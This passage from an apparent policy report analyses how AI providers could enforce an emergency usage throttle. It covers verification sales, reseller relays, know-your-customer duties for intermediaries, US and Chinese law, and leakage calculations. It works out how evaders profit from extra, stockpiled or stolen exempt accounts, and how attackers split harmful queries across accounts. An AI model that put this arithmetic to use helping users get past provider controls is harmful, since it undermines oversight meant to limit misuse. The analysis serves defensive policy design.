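A business that uses World ID can choose between an Orb scan, a government ID and a selfie. The choice matters to a provider that wants to count people, because the Orb was built to recognise someone who has enrolled before and a selfie is the easiest of the three to fake. Axios describes uses by Zoom, Tinder, DocuSign and others, mostly to show that a person is behind a call, a profile or a signature. Okta and Vercel are working on ways to verify that a human approved an AI system's action. None of these uses limits how much one person can use an AI model.

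A large American provider could not switch to World ID in an emergency, because most of its customers would not have one and would first need to be scanned by an Orb, World's scanning device. World said in April that it would place enough Orbs in San Francisco, New York and Los Angeles for most residents to be within about five to ten minutes of one, but that plan leaves out nearly everyone who lives elsewhere.

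### Making a verified account harder to hand over

Repeated live checks are the most direct defence against the handover of verified accounts, because a seller has to keep appearing after the sale. Adler and colleagues include regular renewal or re-authentication in their definition of a personhood credential.

The labour would cost an operator little. If each of 20,000 recruits spent five minutes a day on a check, the work would take 1,667 hours a day. Five minutes is the upper end of TechNode's estimate for Claude's check. At $2 an hour, the labour would cost about $3,300 a day, or 17 cents an account. Reaching every recruit at the right moment would be harder. An operator can arrange for villagers to take a selfie every morning at eight, but not at a random minute with a short deadline.

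Random checks would also interrupt honest customers. A programmer who leaves an agent running overnight would be asleep when the prompt arrived, and a company's server cannot complete a face scan. If 10 million honest customers each spent five minutes a day on checks, they would lose more than 800,000 hours a day in total. It would be more sensible for a provider to repeat checks only on accounts it already suspects, and accept that well-disguised ones will escape.

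A provider can also bind a credential to a device by keeping its secret in a chip that prevents copying. The seller then can't give copies to many buyers, but can still hand over the phone, and farmers who sell phone verifications already run banks of phones. Adding a face check makes binding stronger. World's system, for example, can compare a new selfie with the picture the Orb took at enrolment. However, World DAO's *Implementing PoP at scale* concedes that nobody can be sure a user's own phone is running the right software or that its camera is sending a genuine picture.

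SecurityBrief US describes a further check that World uses for Zoom video calls, which compares the Orb's signed picture, a live selfie and the face visible in the meeting. This ties the credential to the person who is talking. A request to an AI model arrives as text, so a provider has nothing to compare with the selfie. It can learn that the holder was present when the selfie was taken, but not who wrote the prompts that followed.

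In March 2023, two months before the reports of a black market, Worldcoin described a way to make buying a World ID risky. Someone who had sold their ID could return to an Orb, be scanned again and take it back. A buyer who pays $30 for an ID that the seller can reclaim a week later will want a lower price, or will pay in instalments to keep the seller loyal. The company acknowledged at the time that its precautions did not fully prevent collusion. After the May reports, it told The Block that it had adjusted the in-person sign-up and replaced fixed QR codes with ones that change. Adler and colleagues point out that easy recovery conflicts with a limit of one credential per person, because if someone can cancel a credential and quickly receive a new one, the issuer may lose track of how many that person has used.

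### Privacy

Document checks give passports, selfies and facial measurements to a company that most customers have never heard of. Adler and colleagues object that such checks often collect more data than a website needs to confirm that a customer is human, and that the stored data become a security risk. The worry is greater with an AI provider than with most websites, because people tell chatbots things they would not want linked to their legal name. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reported such worries among users as soon as the checks began.

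Anthropic replies that it does not train models on the data, that Persona may use it only for verification and fraud prevention, and that the images are encrypted. It makes an exception for valid legal demands. These commitments bind the two companies, but not a thief who broke into Persona's systems or a government with a court order.

A personhood credential would remove most of this problem, since the provider would never see a name. A company that reads people's prompts could still identify them, however, and Anthropic has traced some alleged distillation requests to named researchers from the metadata alone. Adler and colleagues accept that other forms of tracking would continue, and that people may speak less freely if they fear a credential reveals their identity, even if it doesn't. They also warn that a hostile government could deny credentials to dissidents, which is one reason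 they want several issuers.

The proposal's two lead authors were working at OpenAI, whose chief executive co-founded the company behind World. The paper discloses this link and says it endorses no particular system.

### People without the right papers

About 850 million people have no official identity document, according to figures that Adler and colleagues cite. Anthropic's check requires an undamaged, unexpired identity document and a phone with a camera. Some people with valid documents also fail identity checks. In *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer describes trying to verify with a Taiwanese identity card while the account was in English. The system reported a mismatch and locked, so the developer could not try again with a passport. OpenAI states in its instructions that its staff cannot override a result.

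Others pass the check and then lose their accounts, apparently because of what it reveals. In October 2026, Claude users reported being banned immediately after uploading Russian passports, according to Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026). One was living on a four-year visa in New Zealand, where Anthropic sells Claude, and others lived in Georgia and Armenia. Anthropic's published policy restricts locations but has no rule about citizenship. The company had not commented, and the one letter a user published cited only unspecified violations, so the passports may not have been the reason. But several people in different countries described the same sequence, which makes a coincidence less likely.

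A personhood credential need not reveal nationality, so a provider that used one only to count people could not exclude them because of their nationality. A provider that has to enforce a regional ban would still need to know where its customers live. Adler and colleagues suggest that a holder could prove this with a separate credential, so a Russian citizen living in New Zealand could prove residence there without showing a Russian passport.

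To avoid excluding people, they mainly propose making credentials optional for the basic service and requiring them only for extras. In an emergency throttle, this would leave people without identity documents a small allowance. However, account farmers could multiply that allowance by opening more unverified accounts, which the credential was supposed to prevent. A shared cap on all unverified accounts would stop this, but farmers could still use most of the capped amount, leaving little for the people it was meant for.

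### People whose faces are sold

Selling a verification may harm the seller long afterwards. Qian warns that a face collected to pass Claude's check can later be used to open fraudulent bank accounts, invent employment records or make deepfakes, and that the person in the picture may face the legal consequences. Qian gives no example of this happening to someone recruited for a Claude account, but the general danger is plausible because people cannot replace their faces as they would a stolen card. The privacy group EPIC similarly argues in *Paying for Iris Scans* that once people's data are on sale, any number of buyers can exploit them repeatedly.

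Payment makes consent doubtful even when the buyer is a legitimate company. Ferreira and do Carmo (2025), in *‘I sold my iris; now what?’*, interviewed people in São Paulo who had taken part in World's scans for money. Brazil's data protection authority later barred the company from offering cryptocurrency or other compensation for biometric data. World denies ever exchanging tokens for iris scans (Biometric Update, *World rebukes coverage of Brazil’s ban on offering crypto for biometrics*), though it did allocate tokens to people who signed up. Such a ban would be much harder to enforce against an agent on a motorcycle than against a company with an office and a name.

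A strict limit of one account per person for life would add a new harm. A villager who sells a verification for a few dollars could permanently lose access to the service if the account then carries a relay's traffic. The provider could let people in that position appeal and start again, but recruiters would soon learn to send their sellers through the appeal process. The provider would then have to choose between forgiving some repeat offenders and shutting out people who may not have understood what they were selling.

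## Customer checks by resellers, clouds and payment firms

A provider can verify an account holder's identity without learning who uses the account. Suppose a software company passes every check and sells a writing assistant, built on Claude, to 40,000 subscribers. Anthropic knows the company's name, address and registration number, but not whether one subscriber has thirty logins or a relay service has bought five hundred subscriptions. Anthropic could refuse to serve such companies, but it would lose much of its business. Otherwise, it has to rely on them to check their own customers, and it needs a way to tell whether they do.

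### How banks handle other banks' customers

Banks have the same problem. A small bank in Ghana that wants to send dollars abroad usually opens a correspondent account at a larger bank, often in New York, and sends its customers' payments through that account. The New York bank receives the payments from the Ghanaian bank, whose customers it has never met.

American law requires the New York bank to examine the foreign bank it serves, but not to identify all of that bank's customers. Under Section 312 of the USA PATRIOT Act (2001), the New York bank must consider the markets the foreign bank serves and its record on money laundering. With riskier clients, it must also find out who owns them and whether they hold correspondent accounts for other banks, much as one relay may buy from another. Section 319 lets the government demand records from the foreign bank. If that bank neither complies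 nor contests the demand in court, the government can give the New York bank ten business days to end the relationship.

A similar rule for AI would let an aggregator resell Claude only if it showed Anthropic how it checks its customers, kept records of those checks, and answered questions about a particular user within a set time, perhaps an hour during an emergency throttle. Anthropic could identify the user by the hashed label it already receives from some aggregators, without needing a name, and the aggregator would answer "verified, one account" or "unverified". An aggregator that could not answer would get a single allowance shared by all its users.

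Customer checks in banking work only if the larger bank examines the smaller banks that send money through it. In 2012 HSBC agreed to pay $1.9 billion to settle US charges that included weak checks on money its Mexican affiliate sent through its American bank. A company that sells AI tokens has a similar financial reason not to look closely at an intermediary that buys a lot of them.

*Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that Nvidia makes smaller cloud companies hand over lists of their customers, with each customer's capacity needs, before it allocates any chips. Nvidia declined to comment. If the report is right, a company that sells something scarce can get this information by contract, without a law. An AI provider would be in the same position during a throttle, because the throttle would deliberately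 make its capacity scarce.

### Where a duty could apply

Several kinds of business handle a relay's traffic, software or money, and each could keep a different record.

| Business | What it could record | Who could ask for it | How a relay would probably respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud or aggregator | The verified customer behind each user label | The model's maker, by contract | Use shell companies or recruited people |
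| App built on a model | An identifier for each end user | The maker or the aggregator | Pose as an app and invent users |
| Hosting company | Who rents the server | Authorities in the host's country | Rent abroad or through a front |
| Code-sharing site | Who published the relay software | Authorities, or the maker through a complaint | Use another copy |
| Shopping site | Sellers, buyers and sales | Mostly Chinese authorities | Sell through chat groups |
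| Payment company | Payer, payee and amount | Authorities, and sometimes the maker | Switch to another payment method |

Clouds and aggregators are the most promising place to start, because there are few large ones, they already have contracts with the model's maker, and they know who pays them. But the checks would cost them money. If an identity check costs $1 and an aggregator keeps 5 per cent of what its customers spend, a customer has to buy $20 of tokens before the fee covers the check. The aggregator would quickly recover the cost from a company that spends thousands a month, but it would lose money on every hobbyist who tried a model once and left.

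Apps are harder to supervise because they have a reason to overstate their user numbers. If a throttle gave each app an allowance in proportion to its users, an app with 1,000 users that reported 10,000 would get ten times its share. A relay posing as an app could do the same. The model's maker could ask for evidence that a random sample of the reported users are real. If a tenth of all reported users are fake, a sample of 20 has an 88 per cent chance of including at least one fake, and a sample of 50 has a chance above 99 per cent. This check would miss real people who had sold their verification to a relay.

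When relays exploit a company's customer-support bot, recording identities is the wrong remedy because visitors to a shop's website have no account there. Limiting what each visitor can ask for would do more, alongside the spending caps that Willison wants.

Hosting companies know who pays for a server and how much traffic passes through it. The 304 relays that Team Cymru examined closely were all on rented servers in the United States, where investigators could demand those records. An operator could respond by renting a server in Tokyo or Frankfurt, which would delay each answer by a fraction of a second.

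Code-sharing sites have the least useful records, because these show who published a program but not who runs it. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* summarises an April 2026 House Foreign Affairs Committee report on relays. GitHub users had copied and modified two of the projects the committee investigated about 11,000 times. If GitHub deleted 99 per cent of those copies, about 110 would remain, and an operator needs only one. Deleting them would also disrupt companies that use the same software for their own API keys.

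The committee also found vendors openly selling Claude access on Taobao. The top listings showed 50,000 transactions and 7,000 repeat purchases. A shopping site that displays such numbers could identify the sellers and remove them. But Taobao belongs to Alibaba, which Anthropic accuses of the largest distillation campaign against it, and American authorities would have trouble getting its records without Chinese help. The committee also named Alibaba, along with Baidu, Tencent and two Beijing universities, among the customers of services built on relay software.

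### What payment records can show

In November 2026, Chainalysis reported on a survey of 100 relays, which it calls proxy services, and found that 40 per cent accepted cryptocurrency as well as ordinary payments. Most of these took stablecoins, which are digital coins designed to hold a fixed value, usually one dollar.

Chainalysis sells police forces, banks and others software for tracing cryptocurrency, so it has a commercial interest in showing that cryptocurrency matters to this trade. Its own figures suggest that cryptocurrency plays a secondary role. Sixty of the 100 services took no cryptocurrency, and most of the other forty could presumably switch to ordinary payments if somebody blocked it. The survey counts services rather than money, so a few large relays could make cryptocurrency's share of payments much higher or lower than 40 per cent. Chainalysis may also find it easier to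 spot relays that accept cryptocurrency.

Still, stablecoin payments appear on a public ledger, so an American investigator can follow money from a relay's wallet to an exchange that may know the owner, and the coin's issuer can often freeze the funds. A WeChat payment leaves a better record of who paid, but that record is in China. A relay that expected American investigators to trace its wallets could open new ones or stop taking cryptocurrency.

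Chainalysis also found that payments from wallets it suspects are linked to China rose above normal in the days after American companies released new models. It suggests that buyers wanted the new capabilities quickly, but acknowledges that the data cannot confirm the cause. If that explanation is right, relays can serve a sudden rush of customers within days, as they would have to after a throttle began.

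Payment companies could tell a provider more about how relays buy accounts. An operator who pays for 500 accounts with 500 virtual cards looks like 500 customers to Anthropic, but the card issuer can see that the cards all belong to one customer. If Anthropic could ask issuers whether two cards have the same owner, it could link the accounts, though issuers would probably need legal permission to answer. Operators could respond by switching to stolen cards, cards in recruits' names, or the middlemen who fund accounts in exchange for cryptocurrency.

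### What American law requires

In most cases, the ban on Chinese users comes from the AI companies' own terms, although Chainalysis attributes it to the US government. A relay that breaks those terms has therefore not necessarily broken a law that a prosecutor can enforce.

For years, export rules did not cover this kind of access. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decided in 2009 that selling computing power over the internet was not subject to its export rules, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. It also considered that a company exported nothing when foreigners used software on its American server, as long as they could not download the software or receive its code. That seems to include someone in Shanghai who gets an answer from Claude.

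Commerce departed from this approach with its June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but the order did not create a general duty to check who uses a model. Brian Egan, a former legal adviser at the State Department and the National Security Council, called the order's controls "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

In January 2024 the Department of Commerce (2024) proposed that American companies that rent out servers and storage should verify the identity of foreign account holders. Baker Botts' *U.S. Government Proposes New Requirements for U.S. IaaS Providers* (2024) explains that the companies' foreign resellers would have had to do the same and keep records, so the proposal covered some customers' customers. Commerce could also have cut off certain foreigners' access altogether (Security Magazine, 2024). The proposal was aimed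 at hackers and the training of large models, but it could have exposed some relay operators too, because they rent servers. An operator with an American shell company might have avoided the check by claiming to be a domestic customer.

The comment period closed in April 2024, and Commerce does not appear to have completed the rule. In January 2025, President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind it, but the customer checks rest mainly on the other, which he issued in 2021. The Cloud Security Act, a June 2026 bill introduced by Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar, would let clouds voluntarily report suspected misuse to Commerce, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Gottheimer said companies needed legal clarity to do so. The bill is further evidence that clouds had no general duty to report.

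The Remote Access Security Act would go further by letting Commerce require licences for remote use of controlled technology, as it does for shipments. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, but its later progress is unclear.

Commerce has since used its existing powers to address part of the same problem. Its new rule, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. An exporter now needs a licence to supply advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of computing power, directly or indirectly, to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres now have to investigate their customers, including indirect owners, so a centre in Malaysia has to check whether its Singaporean customer belongs to a group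 in Beijing.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. Operators cannot avoid it by splitting a Chinese customer's work between two linked data centres. Operators already above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. The rule could still change, since the public can comment until 19 January.

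The administration had imposed customer checks as a condition of particular data-centre deals even before the rule, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026). The government now requires much the same check for computing power that a bank makes on its client banks. But the rule is aimed at companies that rent chips. A relay that resells Claude through a few hundred accounts rents no advanced chips, and nothing in Commerce's description of the rule suggests that Anthropic or an aggregator has to find out who its customers' customers are.

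### What the government recommends

The other American measures are plans or advice. In the White House memo to federal agencies of 23 April 2026, Kratsios promised that the government would share information about distillation with AI companies, help them coordinate, and develop best practices with them. The administration was also considering how to hold foreign companies accountable. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the plan would frighten Chinese laboratories. The September advisory carried out part of the plan by publishing what the agencies knew about the laboratories' methods.

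In that advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that AI companies look for three signs of abuse: subscriptions used far more heavily than normal, new accounts that go straight to their maximum, and traffic on the scale of a large business. They allege that Chinese companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers. Looking for unusually heavy use should help to find these subscriptions, but it would also flag an honest programmer who runs agents all day. Looking for new accounts that go straight to their maximum would work best against farmed accounts, because their operators have to recover the cost of each account before the provider closes it. A patient operator could avoid this check by increasing each new account's use slowly, but would then need more accounts.

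The agencies' other two recommendations, to give suspects less useful answers and to compare information across companies, could affect customers whom the AI company does not know directly. But the advisory is not binding, so an aggregator that prefers not to share its records can ignore it unless its contract with a model's maker requires sharing.

### Chinese rules

China regulates the same trade for different reasons. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in China. Services that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, can have other agencies block it. A relay that openly sells Claude to the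 Chinese public without registering therefore seems to break Chinese rules as well as Anthropic's.

The measures exempt organisations that use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. This exemption can cover a laboratory that buys Claude's answers to train its own model, or a company whose programmers use Claude internally. So the rules would apply more easily to the retail shops than to the largest customers.

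China also requires people to give their real identity for many online services, including messaging accounts and payments, so Chinese authorities are better placed than anyone else to find out who buys from a relay and how often. The Ministry of State Security's warning in June was about leaks of Chinese data, which could be a reason to close relays, but China has no obvious reason to protect an American company's usage limits. If a model were dangerous to both countries, China might want to help enforce a throttle, but the two governments would have to agree in advance on what to ask the payment companies and how quickly.

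### Proposals to go further

*Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Dagher, Xiao and Feldman, 2026) describes the resellers' trade as illegal and argues that Washington already has the tools to go after them. The claim of illegality is strong for operators who use stolen cards or hacked accounts, because that is a crime whatever they sell. Forged documents and shell companies may also amount to fraud. The claim is weaker for someone in Shanghai who pays honestly for a $200 plan and divides it among five friends. Many resellers are also in China, where an American court can do little to them.

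The House committee recommended higher civil and criminal penalties in its report. It argued that companies will treat even serious violations as "a tolerable cost of doing business" while they can expect only delays, negotiation or a manageable fine. This is consistent with Dagher, Xiao and Feldman, since the government may have the legal power to act and still impose penalties too small to deter anyone. But higher penalties have little effect on operators nobody has identified, so they would work only alongside better records.

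A commentary from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, proposes getting those records from the whole market. It compares distillation to the spyware trade, in which companies restructure faster than governments can update lists of banned names. It recommends treating subsidiaries, resellers and investors as one system and making companies disclose their vendors and ultimate owners all the way down the chain. This would address the Singapore subsidiary better than a list of banned firms would, but it would do little about a villager who sells a verification, because the villager is the account's legal owner.

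*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, is the best-known proposal for customer checks by computing companies. They wanted the American government to make companies that rent out computing power keep records, report high-risk customers, and identify customers who use enough power to develop the most advanced models. They argued that this would be more precise than restricting chip sales, because a cloud can limit a customer's computing power or cut off access at any time, while a government cannot easily recall a chip. The November rule applies part of this idea to Chinese companies.

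Egan and Heim limit the cost of customer checks by setting a threshold, so that only the few customers who might be training a frontier model are checked. A threshold works less well for resale. By the rough estimate given earlier, the 17 relays that Team Cymru saw contacting Anthropic directly sent it an average of about 150 million tokens a day each. A duty for anyone handling more than a billion tokens a day would easily cover OpenRouter but miss the average relay in this group. Lowering the threshold to 100 million would catch that relay, but also any company that made 1,200 average agent requests a day. Even then, the relay's operator could stay under the threshold by splitting its traffic between two accounts.

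Companies may also drop customers to avoid the cost of checking them. Large banks responded to stricter rules by closing many correspondent accounts, particularly those of banks in small and poor countries, because the checks cost more than the accounts earned. AI providers might similarly stop selling through small resellers in Africa or Central Asia. Some of those resellers' honest customers would then have no authorised seller and could turn to relays.

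Chip sellers have already reacted in this way. According to Faisal, CNBC reported a week after the November rule that distributors were refusing to supply Nvidia chips to cloud companies that rented any capacity to Chinese firms, even though the rule allows access below the threshold. Thousands of chips bought for these companies' data centres had gone on sale second-hand. This shows that a rule can change behaviour quickly when it affects something buyers cannot get elsewhere.

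Every genuine request to Claude eventually reaches Anthropic or a cloud authorized to sell Claude, however many relays it passes through. Anthropic can therefore require aggregators in any country to keep records as a condition of sale. This gives it some of the leverage that American banks have when they set conditions for foreign banks that need dollars. American hosting and payment companies lack this leverage over relays, because a relay can switch to a foreign competitor.

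That leverage is lost when the customer will accept another model. Cody (2026) argues in *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* that the government struggled to sustain its June order because comparable capabilities remained available elsewhere. Strict checks on Claude's intermediaries would likewise push some customers to aggregators that offer open-weight models and require only a cryptocurrency wallet. For a throttle to cover all AI use, companies that host other models, including those outside the United States, would need the same duty to check customers.

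## How much use would escape an emergency throttle

A relay service's customers have no account with Anthropic, but every genuine Claude answer they receive comes from chips that Anthropic or one of its cloud partners runs. Qian writes that the relay operator, rather than the provider, controls inference (running a model to produce an answer) for these customers. The operator decides who can use the service, but it has no copy of Claude. If Anthropic and its cloud partners ran Claude on half as many chips, all the accounts together could get only about half as many answers, however many were fake.

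Extra accounts therefore do not cause leakage when a provider caps its total output. Use leaks when a provider caps each account separately, exempts essential users or suspends one user, and when customers move to companies outside the throttle. Nobody has tried such a throttle, so the user numbers, prices and account lifetimes in these calculations are illustrative. The calculations show what leakage depends on but cannot predict how large it would be.

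In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty ways of monitoring and controlling deployed AI models, and found that fifteen rest on technology that large providers already run commercially. That rating covers only whether the technology exists. Ansari considers the technology ready for use against users of low to medium capability if the company running the model cooperates. Users who spread their queries over many identities are one of the threats Ansari names. The ratings are mostly one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven of the twenty and agreed exactly on five.

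### Who gets the remainder under a total cap

Suppose a provider has a million users, and one unit is the amount an ordinary user needs in a day. Of these users, 950,000 want 1 unit a day and 50,000 want 50. Together they use 3.45 million units a day, and the heavy users account for 72 per cent of that.

In an emergency the provider limits total output to 1.2 million units. If it served the same share of everyone's requests, a student with one question a day and a company running agents all night would each get about 35 per cent of what they wanted. If it divided the capacity as evenly as possible, each light user would still get their full unit and each heavy user would get 5 units.

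Now suppose that 5,000 of the heavy users hold ten accounts each. The provider sees 95,000 heavy accounts instead of 50,000, and the 250,000 units available for them come to 2.6 per account. Each person with ten accounts gets 26 units. The other 45,000 heavy users lose almost half their allowance to these evaders, dropping from 5 units to 2.6, but total use stays at 1.2 million.

A total cap could work without the provider's customer records. The essay Keep the Future Human describes chips with built-in metering, which would let an authority license only a certain amount of training or inference. The meters would measure computation regardless of which account used it, but they would miss computation on chips without meters.

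### Caps on each account

A provider may prefer to cap each account, because it then doesn't have to decide how to divide a fixed total. A user who wants *d* units and holds *k* accounts, each capped at *c*, gets min(*d*, *kc*), the smaller of what the user wants and what the accounts allow together.

If every user has one account and each account is capped at 5 units, light users still get 950,000 units and heavy users get 250,000. Total use falls from 3.45 million units to 1.2 million, an intended cut of 2.25 million. If 5,000 of the heavy users hold ten accounts each, they each get min(50, 10 × 5) = 50 units, as much as before the throttle. That is 45 units more than each would get with one account, or 225,000 in total, so the leakage is 10 per cent of the intended cut.

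In this example, one user in 200 evades the cap, and this undoes a tenth of the cut in use. A provider that judged the problem by the number of evaders would badly underestimate it, because the heaviest users have the most reason to evade. If the 5,000 evaders held three accounts each, each would get 15 units and the leakage would be 2.2 per cent. If every heavy user held ten accounts, the throttle would not cut use at all.

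These evaders normally use 250,000 units, about 7 per cent of the total. That is more than twice the top of the provisional range given earlier for resale's share of Claude use, so 10 per cent would be a high figure if evaders could only use today's resale market, but too low if many companies opened their own spare accounts once a throttle began.

Lowering the cap weakens a fixed number of accounts.

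| Cap per account | Use without evasion | What ten accounts give a heavy user | Leakage | Accounts needed to get 50 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.45 million | 50 | 10% | 5 |
| 5 | 1.2 million | 50 | 10% | 10 |
| 2 | 1.05 million | 20 | 3.8% | 25 |
| 1 | 1.0 million | 10 | 1.8% | 50 |

Lowering the cap from 5 units to 1 takes away four of each honest heavy user's five remaining units and does not affect light users. Any cap below 1 would restrict light users too. At half a unit, they would lose a total of 475,000 units a day.

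Such a cap would immediately reduce how much relays can use, because they already try to use their accounts fully. A relay that draws 50 units a day from each of 1,000 accounts would fall from 50,000 units to 5,000 under a cap of 5, and would need 10,000 accounts to recover. Someone who uses 50 units a day on one account and has nine idle ones could keep using 50 by spreading the work across all ten. A large pool of accounts that are already busy therefore adds less to leakage than a smaller number of spare accounts.

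If the provider capped only the number of prompts, a user with a single account could also get around the cap by packing several tasks into each prompt. A cap on tokens would prevent this, and a smaller context window (the amount of text a model can handle at once) would partly prevent it. *Deployment Corrections* lists a smaller context window as a separate restriction.

The period a cap covers also matters. A daily cap of 5 units and a monthly cap of 150 allow the same use over thirty days, but under the monthly cap a heavy user with the full allowance left could continue at 50 units a day for three days. The monthly cap would therefore have no effect on that user in a two-day emergency.

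### What evasion costs under a lower cap

Suppose an account costs $30 and lasts ten days before the provider closes it. If the owner can use 100 units a day, the account yields 1,000 units at 3 cents each. With a cap of 10 units a day, it yields 100 units at 30 cents each. The price per unit is the account's price divided by the number of days it lasts times the daily cap, so halving either the cap or the time the provider takes to find the account doubles the price per unit. At a cap of 5 units a day, each unit costs 60 cents, and at a cap of 1, each costs $3.

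If the official price of a unit were 20 cents, a throttle with a cap of 10 would make resold use expensive instead of cheap. Students and hobbyists who buy from relays to save money would mostly stop. Those in countries where the provider does not sell might pay a little more, and a firm with a deadline might pay much more.

The price would do much less to stop an attacker. A criminal group that needs 1,000 units a day could get them from 100 accounts under a cap of 10, at an average cost of $300 a day. Even under a cap of 1, it would pay $3,000 a day, which it could afford if it expected a large ransom. Lower caps would thus do little to stop a small number of determined people, although they are a good way to reduce total use.

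Sellers might not have enough accounts to meet demand. The 5,000 evaders in the example need 45,000 extra accounts, more than twice the number in the largest pool Anthropic has described, and they have to replace 4,500 a day. With a cap of 2, they would need 120,000 extra accounts to recover all their use. Sellers who could not meet that demand would raise the price of an account far above $30.

### Stockpiles and the length of the emergency

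An operator who expects a throttle can open accounts in advance. At the 29 cents calculated earlier for a successful phone verification, 45,000 free accounts would cost only about $13,000. Paid plans are expensive to hoard because the owner has to renew them every month.

How much a stockpile matters depends on how long the throttle lasts. Suppose the provider stops all new sign-ups when the throttle begins and closes the evaders' 45,000 extra accounts at a steady rate, so that the average one lasts ten days. Half of them are gone after a week. Now suppose instead that nobody has prepared, but sellers can open 2,000 accounts a day, which also last ten days on average. The cap is 5 in both cases.

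| Time since the throttle began | Leakage with a stockpile and no new accounts | Leakage with new accounts and no stockpile |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 0% |
| 1 day | 9.0% | 0.4% |
| 7 days | 5.0% | 2.2% |
| 30 days | 0.5% | 4.2% |

Freezing sign-ups makes little difference in an emergency of a day or two, because nearly all the leakage comes from accounts that people already hold, but it matters a great deal in an emergency that lasts a month. Long throttles are plausible. *Deployment Corrections* describes a hypothetical case in which a developer brings back a limit on prompts per hour after criminals misuse its model, and keeps it for several months while it identifies them.

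Advance warning of a throttle would give people time to stock up on accounts. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* reports that under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown after a loss of control, or after unintended conduct by a model that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. News of a disaster that size might well come out days before any order, alerting account sellers. A provider could throttle first and explain afterwards, but then its honest customers would get no warning either.

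The provider could also give full allowances only to accounts that were active in the previous month, which would make a stockpile of idle accounts worthless. Operators could get around this by sending a few requests a week through every spare account, at some cost and with some risk that the provider would spot the pattern. The rule would also limit honest people who use the service only a few times a year and might need it during the emergency.

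### Exempt and suspended users

Exempting essential users from the cap lets other people evade it with stolen accounts. Suppose the provider exempts 1,000 of the 50,000 heavy users because they are hospitals, power companies and similar organisations. If a stolen exempt account can draw 10,000 units a day, 23 such accounts would restore more use than the 5,000 evaders did.

The provider can prevent most of this by holding each exempt organisation to 120 per cent of its normal use. All 1,000 together could then pass on at most 10,000 units a day, less than 0.5 per cent of the intended cut. A thief would also compete with the owner for the same allowance, so the owner would probably notice. But a hospital may need far more than its limit during a disaster, so somebody at the provider would have to be available to raise it.

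Some essential users will not be on the list when the throttle begins. In the hypothetical case just mentioned, the developer contacts safety-critical customers that it had not approved beforehand and discusses switching them to other systems. That works for a power company with an account manager, but a rural clinic that uses Claude through someone else's app may not know that a list exists.

Suspending a single user either works almost completely or hardly at all, depending on whether the provider can recognise that user again. If a provider takes 24 hours to find a suspended attacker's new account and the attacker takes two hours to get another, the attacker is active 92 per cent of the time. If the provider also needs only two hours, the figure falls to 50 per cent, but if the attacker keeps a spare account ready, it rises to almost 100 per cent. Qian adds that an attacker can divide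 a dangerous question into harmless-looking parts and send them through different accounts. The provider may then never find activity that would justify a suspension.

### Moves to providers outside the throttle

Even a perfect cap at one company leaves customers free to use another. Suppose the providers that take part in a throttle handle 80 per cent of all AI use and cut that use by 60 per cent, which removes 48 per cent of the total. If customers move a quarter of the lost use to other providers, without breaking any rule, the leakage is 25 per cent and total use falls by only 36 per cent.

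The other providers would go from 20 per cent of the original total to 32, so they would need room for 60 per cent more work. Wider participation would therefore both cut more use directly and leave less capacity elsewhere to absorb displaced use. If the throttle covered 95 per cent of use, a 60 per cent cut would remove 57 percentage points. The remaining providers, starting with 5 per cent of use, could absorb 3 points if they again grew by 60 per cent. Total use would fall by 54 per cent, and leakage would drop to about 5 per cent.

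Leakage through extra accounts adds to leakage through displacement. In the earlier example of a throttle with 80 per cent coverage, the intended cut is 48 per cent of total use. If 10 per cent of that cut returns through extra accounts, 43.2 percentage points remain. If a quarter of that remaining cut is displaced elsewhere, total use falls by 32.4 per cent, and the leakage is almost a third of the intended cut.

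Some of the use that does not move will only be postponed. A company that puts off translating its archive will run the job when the throttle ends, and if many do the same, the provider may have its busiest day right then. Lifting the cap in steps would spread that demand out.

If the throttle is aimed at one misbehaving model, users switching to other models does little harm. If it is meant to stop attackers from using AI to break into computers, its effect depends on how good the alternatives are at that task. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in July 2026 that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A throttle on the newest closed models would therefore deny attackers roughly half a year of progress,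 and would do little about a technique that models could already carry out well a year before.

The House bill would increase participation only among large American developers. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* reports penalties of up to $20 million a day for a company that defies an emergency shutdown order. Congress had not passed the bill by 26 November, when Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that Lieu wanted it passed before the new Congress took over.

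### A developer's own use

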